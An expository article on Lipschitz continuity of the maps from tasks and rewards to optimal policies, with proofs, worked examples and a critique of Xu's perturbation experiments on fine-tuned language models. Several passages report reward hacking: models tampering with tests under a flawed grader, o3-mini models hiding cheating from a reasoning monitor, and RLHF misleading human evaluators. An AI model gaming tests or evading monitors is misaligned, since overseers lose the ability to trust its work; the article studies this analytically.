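# Lipschitz continuity of the map from task to controller, and what it says about distribution shift

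## What it means for a task-to-controller map to be Lipschitz

In control theory and reinforcement learning, a task-to-controller map assigns to each task the controller that performs it best. The map is Lipschitz continuous if the controller changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the task. The smallest such multiple is the map's Lipschitz constant.

The constant matters mainly for systems that receive their task after training. Such a system has examples of the right behaviour for some tasks and has to extrapolate to others, which is harder if the right behaviour changes a lot between neighbouring tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) use the constant as a stand-in for the difficulty of generalising to unseen tasks. They rely on older results in learning theory to link the two, and list this reliance as a limitation.

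### Tasks, policies and the map between them

A task specification θ is the input that defines the goal. It may be a reward function (a score for each state and action), a matrix of costs, or a target position. A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that gives an action for every state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses the general form, in which the rule gives a probability for each action, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action.

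In a car's satellite navigation, the destination is the task specification, the car's position is the state, and the policy is the full set of directions, one turn for every junction in the region, including those the driver reaches only by mistake. The task-to-controller map takes a destination and returns that whole set. Moving the destination two doors down the street changes the directions at one junction, or perhaps none, but moving it across a river may change them at dozens.

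Slutzky and colleagues use the same setup. Only the reward depends on θ, not the transition dynamics, and the policy receives θ along with its observations. In one experiment, a simulated quadcopter flies to a target position. The state is twelve numbers (position, tilt angles and the velocities of both), the action is the thrust of the four rotors, and the reward is minus the squared distance to the target. Cross-task generalisation means how closely a learned policy matches the intended one on tasks absent from training, which they measure by comparing the two policies' outputs on identical inputs. Comparing rewards could mislead, because a safety requirement can change the reward that even a perfect policy collects.

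A map from tasks to controllers must assign exactly one controller to each task, but a task can have several optimal controllers, just as two routes can be equally fast. A tie-breaking rule makes the map well defined, though it may still jump at the tie. Slutzky and colleagues address this problem in robust control by always choosing the optimal controller that a standard construction produces.

### The constant and what it depends on

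For a map f from tasks to controllers,

Lip(f) = sup d(f(θ), f(θ′)) / d(θ, θ′), over all pairs of tasks θ ≠ θ′,

where each d is a distance suited to its own space. The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound: a maximum, except that no single pair need attain it. The line 2x has constant 2 and the wave sin x has constant 1. The parabola x² has constant 2 on the interval from 0 to 1 and none at all on the whole line, since its slope grows without limit. For a matrix acting on vectors, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

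This constant is global because the supremum runs over all pairs of tasks. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, call a function locally Lipschitz at a point if some constant works for all pairs within some small ball around it, and uniformly Lipschitz if one constant works everywhere. The function √θ, for 0 < θ ≤ 1, is locally Lipschitz at every point but has no global constant, because its slope grows without bound as θ approaches 0. The slope is 0.5 at θ = 1, 5 at θ = 0.01 and 50 at θ = 0.0001. If tasks below 0.01 are excluded, the function has a global constant of 5. A Lipschitz constant therefore depends on both the map and the set of tasks, and quoting it without the set is incomplete.

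If the set of tasks contains the straight line between any two of its members, the global constant equals the largest local one, so one small region where the map is steep can determine it, however flat the map is elsewhere. The local constant is more useful to an engineer who slightly adjusts a familiar task, because the global constant may be far too pessimistic for small changes. A guarantee for tasks not yet specified requires the global constant. According to Slutzky and colleagues, classical results for the linear-quadratic regulator (the optimal controller for linear dynamics and quadratic cost) are typically local, or give the constant only implicitly.

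The choice of distances matters just as much. Suppose two houses face each other across a river, 0.1 km apart in a straight line but 10 km apart by road, and the directions to them differ at 40 junctions. Between these houses, the map from destinations to directions changes by 400 junctions per kilometre of straight-line distance, but by only 4 per kilometre of driving distance. The map is the same in both cases, but the rate is lower for driving distance because it includes the detour to the nearest bridge.

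Even distances that look interchangeable can give different Lipschitz constants. In an example from Rawat, two states both lead to the second state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much. The matrix with rows (1, 9) and (0, 10) maps the two rewards to the two long-run values. The Lipschitz constant of this map is exactly 10 if the size of a vector is its largest absolute entry (the supremum norm), and about 13.47 if it is the Euclidean length.

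Le Lan and colleagues show that every bounded function is Lipschitz if any two different points are exactly 1 apart, and that only constant functions are Lipschitz if all points are at distance 0. They prove this for distances between states, but the same argument works for tasks. So we learn little from knowing that a map is Lipschitz unless the distance reflects which tasks resemble each other. For target positions or cost matrices, a reasonable distance already exists. For tasks in plain language, such as the customer-records jobs that Slutzky and colleagues give to a language model, someone has to define one.

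The Lipschitz condition also requires a distance between controllers. A linear controller multiplies the state x by a fixed matrix, the gain K, so the natural choice is a distance between gains. Slutzky and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, for both cost matrices and gains. Two close gains can still produce very different actions far from the origin, because the difference between the actions can be as large as the distance between the gains times the length of x.

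### Three properties that share a name

"Lipschitz" turns up in three different claims about learned controllers, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

A policy can be Lipschitz in the state, in which case we hold the task fixed and compare the policy's actions in two nearby states. Le Lan and colleagues study this kind of smoothness. They show that the long-run value of a policy is Lipschitz in the state if the rewards, the transitions and the policy all are, and if γ·L_P·(1 + L_π) is below 1, where L_P and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the transitions and the policy. They also show that the assumption on the policy can be demanding, since a continuous deterministic policy has to choose the same action everywhere if the state space is connected and the actions are discrete.

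A neural network can be Lipschitz in its inputs, which for a multi-task agent include both the state and the task. Its Lipschitz constant describes the learned function, whether or not that function is correct. For a network that alternates matrices with ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero), the product of each matrix's largest stretch factor is an upper bound on this constant. The bound depends only on the network's weights, so it gives no information about the correct controller.

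The third property, and the subject here, is that the correct controller is a Lipschitz function of the task. This property does not depend on training.

A controller's Lipschitz constant in the state can be very different from its constant in the task. Suppose the state x is a single number and the correct action for task θ is −√θ·x. At θ = 0.0001 the gain is 0.01, so moving the state by one unit changes the action by only 0.01. But at the same θ and x = 1, the action changes at a rate of 50 per unit of θ. A controller that plays −100x for every task has constant 100 in the state and 0 in the task. A network with Lipschitz constant 5 in the task cannot reproduce the correct action near θ = 0.0001 and x = 1, no matter how many examples it receives, because the correct action changes with θ ten times faster than the network's output can.

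### Contractions and the fixed-point bound

Few optimal controllers have a simple formula in θ that one could differentiate. Usually they come from solving an equation x = T_θ(x), where T_θ is an operator that depends on the task. A solution is called a fixed point of T_θ. The Bellman operator of reinforcement learning and the Riccati operator of linear control are examples of T_θ. Bounding how far the solution moves when the task changes requires a condition on T_θ, such as contraction.

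A contraction is a map T from a space to itself that shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor κ below 1, its modulus:

d(T(x), T(y)) ≤ κ·d(x, y) for all x and y.

A contraction is a map T from a space to itself whose Lipschitz constant κ is below 1. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction on a complete space has exactly one fixed point, and that applying T repeatedly from any starting point converges to it. After k applications, the distance to the fixed point is at most κᵏ times the original distance. Rawat illustrates the theorem with T(x) = x/2 + 1, whose fixed point is 2. Starting from 0, the iterates are 1, 1.5, 1.75, ..., and each step halves the distance to 2.

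Each step between iterates is at most κ times as long as the one before, so the total length is bounded by a geometric series with a finite sum. In a complete space, the iterates therefore converge to a limit, which T must leave in place. T cannot have two fixed points, because it would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are. Completeness means that every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit inside the space. Rawat gives the example of T(x) = x/2 on the numbers above 0 and up to 1, where the iterates approach 0, which is not in the space, so T has no fixed point. Spaces of vectors and matrices of finite size are complete, so the condition rarely causes trouble in practice.

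Now let the task vary. Assume that every T_θ is a contraction with the same modulus κ, and that changing the task moves the operator's output by at most M per unit: d(T_θ(x), T_θ′(x)) ≤ M·d(θ, θ′) for every x. Let x be the fixed point for θ and x′ the fixed point for θ′. Then

d(x, x′) = d(T_θ(x), T_θ′(x′))

≤ d(T_θ(x), T_θ(x′)) + d(T_θ(x′), T_θ′(x′))

≤ κ·d(x, x′) + M·d(θ, θ′).

The first line holds because both points are fixed, the second is the triangle inequality, and the third uses the two assumptions. Moving κ·d(x, x′) to the left and dividing by 1 − κ gives the fixed-point bound:

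d(x, x′) ≤ M/(1 − κ) · d(θ, θ′).

Rawat's example, with the 1 replaced by a task θ, is T_θ(x) = x/2 + θ. It has κ = 0.5 and M = 1, so the bound is 2. The fixed point is 2θ, so raising θ from 1 to 1.1 moves it from 2 to 2.2. That is twice the change in the task, so the bound is exact. For a fixed x, the operator's output rises by only 0.1. The other 0.1 comes from feeding the new solution back through the operator, which adds half of the change, then half of that half, and so on. With M still 1, the bound is 10 at κ = 0.9 and 100 at κ = 0.99, so it depends mostly on how close κ is to 1.

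Slutzky and colleagues prove the bound for the Riccati operator. Here M = 1 because the cost matrix that specifies the task enters the operator as an added term. The operator is a contraction only on a limited set of matrices, so they first have to show that it maps that set into itself, a step the method usually requires outside the simplest cases.

The bound can be loose. If the example is instead T_θ(x) = −x/2 + θ, the modulus is still 0.5 and the bound is still 2, but the fixed point is θ/1.5, so the true constant is about 0.67. The constant is smaller because successive rounds of feedback partly cancel. The bound doesn't reflect this because the modulus measures only how much the operator shrinks distances, not the direction.

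An operator that is not a contraction can still have a solution, and that solution need not be sensitive. Rawat considers matrices such as A with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). This matrix stretches some vectors to 2.12 times their Euclidean length, so it is not a contraction in that distance, yet its powers shrink to zero. The operator x ↦ Ax + θ has a fixed point for every θ, and inverting I − A shows that the fixed point moves by at most about 8.5 per unit of θ. The fixed-point bound does not apply here in Euclidean distance, but when the bound fails, the only problem may be the choice of distance.

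### From the fixed point to the controller

The fixed point is hardly ever the controller itself. In reinforcement learning it is a value function, which records how much reward each state promises, and in linear control it is a matrix of long-run costs. A further map g reads the controller off from it. If g has Lipschitz constant L_g, a change of task passes through both maps in turn and the constants multiply:

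Lip(task-to-controller map) ≤ L_g · M/(1 − κ).

If the controller in the example is k = 3x, a change of 0.1 in θ moves the fixed point by 0.2 and the controller by 0.6, so the constant is 3 × 2 = 6. If g also depends directly on θ, its constant in θ is added to this product. Slutzky and colleagues' proof for the linear-quadratic regulator uses the same approach. One lemma bounds the change in the cost matrix, and the next multiplies that bound by the constant of the formula that turns the cost matrix into a gain. The product can be larger than the true constant even when both factors are exact, because the change of task that moves the fixed point most may not move it in the direction to which g is most sensitive.

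All of this assumes that g has a finite constant. A map that chooses the best action from a list has none, because its choice can jump even when the value function is arbitrarily smooth in the task. Suppose that two actions are worth 3 and 5 under one task, and 4.5 and 4 under another. The best attainable value falls by only 0.5, from 5 to 4.5, although the first action's value changes by 1.5. Rawat proves that, in general, two maxima never differ by more than the largest gap between corresponding entries. The best action, however, switches from the second to the first, and a much smaller change in values can cause the same switch. If the values go from (5, 5.001) to (5.001, 5), each moves by only 0.001, but the best action still switches. If we count two different actions as 1 apart, the ratio of the change in action to the change in values is 1,000, and it grows without bound as the two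 values get closer together.

With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so as one task changes gradually into another, the policy must either stay the same or jump. If the tasks form one connected piece, any map to such policies that ever responds to the task is therefore discontinuous and has no global Lipschitz constant. Le Lan and colleagues use the same argument for states to show that a continuous deterministic policy with discrete actions is constant. The map can avoid jumps if actions are continuous, as in linear control, where a gain can change by any amount, or if policies are randomised, so that their probabilities can shift gradually from one action to another.

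### Distribution shift over tasks

The comparison so far has been between two tasks, but in practice a system trains on many tasks and is then used on many others. Distribution shift over tasks means that the tasks in use follow a different probability distribution from the tasks in training. The states the system visits and the dynamics it acts on may also shift, but those are separate changes, and either can happen while the tasks stay the same.

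The Wasserstein-1 distance, W1, measures such a shift in terms of the distance between tasks. Picture each distribution as a pile of sand with total mass 1. A transport plan lays down how much sand goes from each place to each other place so that the training pile takes the shape of the pile in use. W1 is the average distance that the sand travels under the cheapest plan:

W1(p, q) = inf E[d(θ, θ′)], over all joint distributions of (θ, θ′) in which θ follows p and θ′ follows q.

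The infimum, written "inf", is the greatest lower bound. Le Lan and colleagues use the same definition for distributions over next states.

Suppose a quadcopter trains on two targets on a line, at 0 m and 1 m, each half of the time. In use, the first target appears a quarter of the time and the second three quarters. The optimal transport plan moves a quarter of the probability mass by one metre, so W1 = 0.25 m. If the targets were 10 m apart, the same change in frequency would give 2.5 m. If instead the frequencies stay at one half and both targets move by 10 cm, to 0.1 m and 1.1 m, W1 is 0.1 m, even though none of the training tasks recur. Total variation, which compares only the probabilities, is 0.25 for the change in frequency and 1, its maximum, for the 10 cm shift, so it ranks the two cases in the opposite order. For a controller that varies smoothly with the target, the W1 ranking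 is more sensible.

W1 and the Lipschitz constant L use the same distance between tasks, so if a quantity is L-Lipschitz in the task, its average changes by at most L·W1 when the task distribution changes. Error bounds under distribution shift start from this fact. Recording the quadcopter's targets in centimetres instead of metres multiplies W1 by 100 and divides L by 100, so their product is unchanged.

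## Rewards and policies in discounted decision problems and language models

In reinforcement learning, a reward function specifies the task, and the fixed-point bound applies almost directly. It limits how far the long-run values of actions can move when the reward changes, but not how far the optimal policy can move, because a small change in reward can switch which action is best.

### From rewards to action values

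A discounted decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. At each step an agent sees the state s, picks an action a, collects the reward R(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A reward t steps later counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. Only the reward function varies between tasks.

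Let U_R(s, a) be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Textbooks call this the optimal action value and usually write it Q*. It is the fixed point of the Bellman operator,

(T_R U)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of U(s′, a′)].

The operator takes any table of guesses U and returns a new table, in which each entry is the immediate reward plus the discount factor times the highest guess at the next state.

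To see that T_R is a contraction, take two tables whose entries differ by at most D. Their maxima at any next state also differ by at most D, averaging over next states cannot widen the difference, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to γD. The reward is the same in both cases and cancels. So T_R has modulus γ in the supremum norm, written ‖·‖∞. The reward enters the operator as an added term, which makes M = 1, and the fixed-point bound becomes

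‖U_R − U_R′‖∞ ≤ ‖R − R′‖∞ / (1 − γ).

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves this bound as the first step of an analysis of language models and notes that it is a standard result. The constant equals 1 + γ + γ² + ..., the total weight of all future steps, so it is large when the agent looks far ahead. It is 10 for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

The constant cannot be smaller, because if every reward rises by 0.01 and γ is 0.99, every action value rises by exactly 1. But the optimal policy does not change, since it depends on the differences in value between actions and all actions gain equally.

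### Why the optimal policy can jump

Suppose an agent chooses once between going left and going right. Each action leads to an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, and gives a constant reward per step, starting with the first. If both rewards are 1 and γ is 0.99, both actions are worth 100. Every optimal policy goes left if the left reward is raised by one millionth, and right if it is lowered by one millionth. These two reward functions are two millionths apart, but the total variation distance between their optimal policies is 1. The ratio of policy distance to reward distance is 500,000, and halving the change in reward doubles this ratio. No tie-breaking rule helps, because neither reward function produces a tie.

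Xu gives general conditions for this when the states and actions form compact metric spaces, as any finite sets do. If every state has exactly one optimal action under R and under all rewards sufficiently close to R, then the optimal policy is continuous at R, meaning that as rewards approach R, the chosen action in each state approaches the action chosen under R. If some state has two or more optimal actions, but only finitely many, then every rule for selecting a deterministic optimal policy is discontinuous at R.

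Xu proves the discontinuity by choosing the values first and then finding a reward that produces them. Starting from the reward would be awkward, because changing it for one action in one state can change the values of many other states, making it hard to show that the tie breaks as intended. He adds a small bump of height ε to the value of one tied action, leaves the other tied actions alone, and solves the Bellman equation for the reward that produces the new values U: R(s, a) = U(s, a) − γ · E[max over a′ of U(s′, a′)]. This reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)ε, but it makes the favoured action the only optimal one in that state. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the policy change cannot be bounded in terms of the reward change.

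Randomising over the tied actions doesn't remove the jump either. If the policy gives each of m tied actions probability 1/m, the bump moves all the probability to one action, and the policy changes by (m − 1)/m in total variation, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.9 for ten.

Xu also shows that an arbitrarily small change of reward can remove actions from the optimal set but cannot add one that was clearly worse. At a tie, such a change can therefore only move the policy among actions that were already optimal under the original reward.

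If there are finitely many states and actions, the continuous case is very simple. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) contains a proof that, if the optimal action is unique in every state and leads the runner-up by a positive gap, the optimal policy does not change at all for nearby parameters. The 1/(1−γ) bound gives the size of this neighbourhood for changes of reward. If the smallest gap in action values is g and rewards change by at most ε, each value moves by at most ε/(1−γ), so the gap closes by at most twice that. The policy stays the same as long as

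ε < g(1 − γ)/2.

If γ = 0.99 and the values of the best and second-best actions differ by at least 0.02 in every state, each reward can change by any amount less than 0.0001 without changing the optimal policy. The local Lipschitz constant of the optimal policy is therefore 0 away from ties. At a tie, an arbitrarily small change in rewards can switch the optimal action, so no finite local Lipschitz constant exists.

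How much this matters depends on how often ties occur. In a finite problem with rewards drawn from a continuous distribution, exact ties have probability zero. This is because the set of tables U with ties has zero volume, and the formula that recovers R from U is Lipschitz, so the corresponding set of rewards also has zero volume. But many rewards that people write down are far from random. A verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one ties all correct answers by construction, and Xu argues that such rewards make discontinuities more severe in practice.

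A jump in the policy also loses very little reward. If π′ is optimal for R′, and R′ is within ε of R, then π′ collects at most 2ε/(1−γ) less than the best policy under R. (The optimal value and the value of π′ each change by at most ε/(1−γ) when the reward changes from R to R′.) In the left-or-right example, the wrong choice loses one ten-thousandth out of 100, which wouldn't matter in a game where only the score counts.

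Xu answers that a language model's output is itself the product, and the reward is only an imperfect proxy for what people want from it. Two outputs can earn the same reward while one is honest and the other deceptive. This seems right, but it means that a tie in reward is dangerous only when the reward omits something people want and the tied outputs differ in it.

Ties make cross-task generalisation look worse if we measure it by comparing a learned policy's outputs with the intended ones, as Slutzky and colleagues do. Suppose a network receives the reward as an input and has Lipschitz constant L, and two rewards 2ε apart have optimal policies that share no action. The network's outputs for the two rewards differ by at most 2Lε, so its error in total variation is at least ½ − Lε for at least one of them, though the resulting loss in return may be negligible.

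### Restoring continuity with an entropy bonus

A common remedy is to pay the policy for being random. The entropy of a policy in a state is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is 0 if one action has all the probability and log|A| if all |A| actions are equally likely. Adding α times the entropy to the reward at every step, with a temperature α > 0, replaces the maximum in the Bellman operator by a smooth version:

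(T_R,α U)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[α log Σ exp(U(s′, a′)/α)], with the sum over a′.

For two actions worth 5 each and α = 0.1, the smooth maximum is 5.069 instead of 5. For values 3 and 5 it is 5 to many decimal places. The optimal policy becomes the softmax

π(a|s) = exp(U(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(U(s, b)/α), with the sum over all actions b,

so an action that is better by α is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

The Lipschitz constant of this policy comes from two steps, one from reward to action values and one from action values to policy. In the first step, raising every value by D raises the smooth maximum by exactly D, and raising some values by less raises it by less. The operator is therefore still a contraction with modulus γ, and the action values are still 1/(1−γ)-Lipschitz in the reward, whatever the temperature. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) finds the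 same pattern for games with very many players and rewards averaged over time. There too, the temperature affects only the step from values to policy, not the constant for the values.

The second step is the softmax. If the value of action i moves at speed vᵢ, between −1 and 1, its probability πᵢ moves at speed πᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)/α, where v̄ is the average speed weighted by the probabilities. The total movement is largest if every speed is 1 or −1. If actions with total probability p move up and the rest move down, the absolute speeds of the probabilities add up to 4p(1−p)/α, which is at most 1/α, at p = ½. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so the softmax has constant 1/(2α). Multiplying the two constants gives the bound that Xu proves:

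TV(π_R, π_R′) ≤ ‖R − R′‖∞ / (2α(1 − γ)) in every state.

In the left-or-right example with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the Lipschitz constant is 1/(2 · 0.1 · 0.01) = 500. If the two actions start tied and the left reward rises by 0.001 while the right reward falls by 0.001, their values move by 0.1 in opposite directions. Left is then better by 0.2, which is twice the temperature α, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. The policy shifts by 0.38, which is within the bound of 500 · 0.001 = 0.5.

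When each reward changes by 0.0001, the shift is 0.0498 and the bound is 0.05, so the constant is essentially exact at a tie. The bound stops being useful once rewards change by more than 0.002, because it then exceeds 1, the maximum possible total variation.

A higher temperature α lowers the Lipschitz constant, but the policy then gives more probability to inferior actions. The bonus is between 0 and α log|A| per step, so its discounted total is at most α log|A|/(1−γ). The softmax policy does at least as well as the ordinary optimal policy when the bonus is counted, so its reward without the bonus can be lower by at most that amount. The product of this bound and the Lipschitz constant is log|A|/(2(1−γ)²), which does not depend on α, so reducing one bound by some factor increases the other by the same factor.

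The table below applies this to the example, with the same change of 0.001 in each reward. Each absorbing state has only one action, so the policy's entropy there is zero.

| Temperature α | Lipschitz constant | Shift of the policy | Bound on lost reward | Reward actually lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.69 | less than 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.38 | 6.9 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.05 | 69 | 0.090 |

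The bound on lost reward is very loose here, partly because it covers a random choice at every step and the agent makes only one. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, show that the loss is usually much smaller than a bound proportional to the temperature. As the temperature α falls, the loss shrinks exponentially in 1/α, at a rate that depends on the problem. For a single choice between two actions whose rewards differ by g, the loss is g/(1 + e^(g/α)). With α = 0.1 and g = 1, that is 0.000045. The loss never exceeds 0.28α, because the agent rarely picks the worse action when g is large and loses little by picking it when g is small.

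Near a tie, the policy is as steep as its Lipschitz constant allows, but the reward given up in the trade-off is often far below its bound. Xu mentions another drawback, which the lost reward doesn't measure. A random policy gives some probability to every nearly optimal output, including subtly flawed or fabricated text that the reward doesn't penalise enough.

### The language-model version

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Often the only reward comes at the end, from a verifier or from a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements. We can then treat the whole response y as one action with reward r(y), and the factor 1/(1−γ) disappears because no further steps follow.

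Developers usually start from a trained reference model and penalise departures from it. The objective is

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses that π generates, and β > 0 is the weight of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that the unique optimum is

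π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective for any policy π equals β(log Z − KL(π ‖ π_β)), and the divergence is zero only if π = π_β.

The Lipschitz constant now follows from the softmax step above. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the identity that makes this work: the penalty equals an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β log π_ref(y). If r changes, the extra reward stays the same, so

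TV(π_r, π_r′) ≤ ‖r − r′‖∞ / (2β).

This is Xu's constant with β in place of α and γ = 0. Xu discusses the KL penalty as a tie-breaker but derives no constant for it. With β = 0.1, the constant is 5. If a revised reward model differs from the old one by at most 0.01 on every possible response, the probability that a response has any given property, such as being rude or in French, changes by at most 0.05. If instead each of T tokens has its own reward, and each of these rewards can change by up to ε, the reward of the whole response can change by up to Tε, and the constant per unit of token reward becomes T/(2β).

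The condition "every possible response" is demanding because a reward model can be accurate on typical text and badly wrong on text the reference model almost never writes. Suppose the reference model tampers with the tests in one of 10,000 coding answers, and a flaw in the grader gives those answers an extra reward of 1. With β = 0.1, the flaw multiplies the odds of tampering by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and the probability of tampering rises from 0.0001 to about 0.69. The flaw changes the average reward over the reference model's answers by only 0.0001, but the bound uses the largest change, which is 1, so it gives 5, which is too large to rule anything out.

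Dymetman points out that under a binary verifier, every distribution over correct answers earns the maximal expected reward, so the reward alone does not favor varied answers over a single repeated one. With the penalty, the optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on being correct as β falls to zero, which preserves the relative frequencies of correct answers. But when β is small, a slight change in reward can greatly alter those frequencies. A bonus of 0.01 for one correct answer multiplies its odds against the others by 1.1 at β = 0.1, and by about 22,000 at β = 0.001. Dymetman notes that some recent recipes for training reasoning models drop the penalty altogether. Without it, the map from reward to policy has no finite Lipschitz constant.

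Reversing the KL divergence in the penalty changes how the policy concentrates. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses a penalty of β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) and finds that the probability outside the best strategy is at most β(1 − ν)/Δ, where ν is the best strategy's probability under the reference model and Δ is its lead in reward. If two strategies start out equally likely, Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the weaker strategy keeps about 4.8% of the probability, compared with 0.0045% under the usual penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the softmax formula that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every action keeps a positive probability, but at 0.0045% few users would ever see the weaker strategy. At an exact tie between two equally likely strategies, both penalties respond to a small change in reward at the same rate, 1/(2β).

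The constant 1/(2β) also holds only if the model can represent any distribution over responses, which a real network can't. In Dymetman's toy example of what may go wrong, there are five possible outputs, three of them correct, and the reference model gives a correct one half of the time. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and stays close to the ideal distribution over correct outputs (total variation 0.07). Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output (total variation 0.54). For small enough β, the concentrated policy scores better on the objective.

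With his numbers, the two candidates tie at β ≈ 0.064. If a model could represent only these two, an arbitrarily small change of reward at that point would move its policy by 0.55 in total variation, although the formula 1/(2β) gives a Lipschitz constant of only about 8. Networks can represent far more than two policies, and usually a continuous range of them. But this set need not be convex, so even though regularisation removes ties between responses, two distant policies may still tie for the best score.

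### Xu's perturbation runs

Many language models are trained on several rewards at once. Xu models this with an effective reward Σ wₖ(s)Rₖ(s, a), where the weight wₖ(s) measures how relevant reward k is to the current text, and the weights sum to 1. If the weights do not depend on the rewards and every Rₖ changes by at most ε, this weighted average also changes by at most ε, so all the constants above stay the same.

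To test how sensitive such training is, Xu trained three versions of a fine-tuned multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct. The prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model. Training ran for one epoch with eight responses per prompt, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

Model-1 and Model-2 used the same prompts in the same proportions and differed only in a slight modification of the safety reward model. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. He then compared the models on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training distribution. He describes the difference between Model-1 and Model-2 as significant and widespread, and the difference between Model-1 and Model-3 as large. He does not say how large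 the modification of the reward model was, and he gives the benchmark scores only in a chart.

These runs cannot give even a rough estimate of a Lipschitz constant without the size of the reward change. Benchmark scores also measure only indirectly how far a policy has moved. Xu describes no repeat runs with identical settings, though he mentions elsewhere that run-to-run variance is common in this kind of training. Some of the difference between Model-1 and Model-2 may therefore be noise, and two runs are too few to estimate how much.

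A further difficulty is that the runs included a KL penalty. For rewards on whole responses, a coefficient of 0.001 gives a Lipschitz constant of 500, so the theory predicts a map that is very steep but has no jumps. The true constant may differ, because the training normalised rewards within each group of eight responses. A large change in policy after a small change in reward would therefore be consistent with either a steep map or a discontinuous one. Model-3 tests something different, because removing prompts changes the data and may change the weights wₖ, which the theorems hold fixed.

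The experiment is suggestive at best. Xu lists the lack of systematic empirical validation among the paper's limitations, although he calls these runs strong evidence in the main text. No replication or rebuttal of them appears to have been published so far. Work in 2026 has instead addressed related questions, mainly collapse and regularisation.

### Findings that fit the theory without testing it

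Most of Xu's empirical discussion reinterprets other groups' results. In experiments at OpenAI, o3-mini models were trained on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed. They learned to tamper with the tests, and cheating attempts reached nearly 80%. Models trained with a grader that penalised tampering did not learn to cheat. When researchers instead penalised reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating, the model passed more tests honestly, but it also learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning, and the monitor caught almost none of this cheating.

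Xu interprets the hidden cheating as a jump between two strategies that earn similar rewards. That is possible, but he concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown. A penalty strong enough to deter open cheating is presumably large for the responses it targets, and a large change in reward can produce a very different policy even if the map from rewards to policies is smooth.

Xu treats losses in instruction-following the same way. Fu and colleagues (2025) found that training for correct reasoning raised the accuracy of four Qwen models on mathematics by 6 to 15 percentage points, while the share of answers that met all of the user's constraints fell by 0.5 to 5.5 points. Xu explains this with a proposition about incomplete rewards. A policy is suboptimal for the complete reward if it reaches a state where some available action is optimal under the training reward and would improve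 on the policy under a missing part of the reward. The proposition is sound, but it concerns a missing term rather than continuity, and declines of a few points don't look much like a discontinuity.

The same problem affects his other cases. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback raised performance as judged by human evaluators by 9.4 points, while true performance fell by 1.8. This shows that the reward was wrong, but nobody compared it with a slightly different reward. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for every token by which its reasoning missed a requested length, and the model learned to keep to that length. This penalty is the closest to the theory's tie-breaker, since it separates equally correct answers. However, missing the length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, which is not an arbitrarily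 small perturbation.

A proper test would change the reward by several known amounts, repeat each run with several random seeds, and measure how much the policy's output probabilities shift. As the reward change shrinks, this shift should level off at a positive value if the map has a jump, or fall in proportion to the change, with a slope that depends on β, if the map is Lipschitz.

### Do results about exact optima apply to partly trained models?

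All the theorems so far concern exact optima, but developers stop training long before a model reaches one. Xu acknowledges this difference and suggests that noise from random batches keeps moving a policy among tied options.

Müller and Cayci study natural policy gradient, a training rule that measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes rather than how much its parameters change. They show exactly what stopping early does in an idealised case with exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a separate parameter for every state and action. If training without regularisation stops at any time t, the resulting policy is the one that would be optimal under a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the starting policy.

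For whole responses, the policy at time t is therefore proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(t·r(y)), and its Lipschitz constant is t/2. Consider two responses that are equally likely at the start, one with a reward higher by 0.001. The better response has probability 0.525 at t = 100, 0.73 at t = 1,000 and more than 0.9999 at t = 10,000. The policy never jumps when the reward changes, but its sensitivity to the reward grows in proportion to training time. This growing sensitivity corresponds to the jump in the theory of exact optima. A partly trained model is therefore less sensitive to near-ties than its eventual optimum, at least in this idealised setting.

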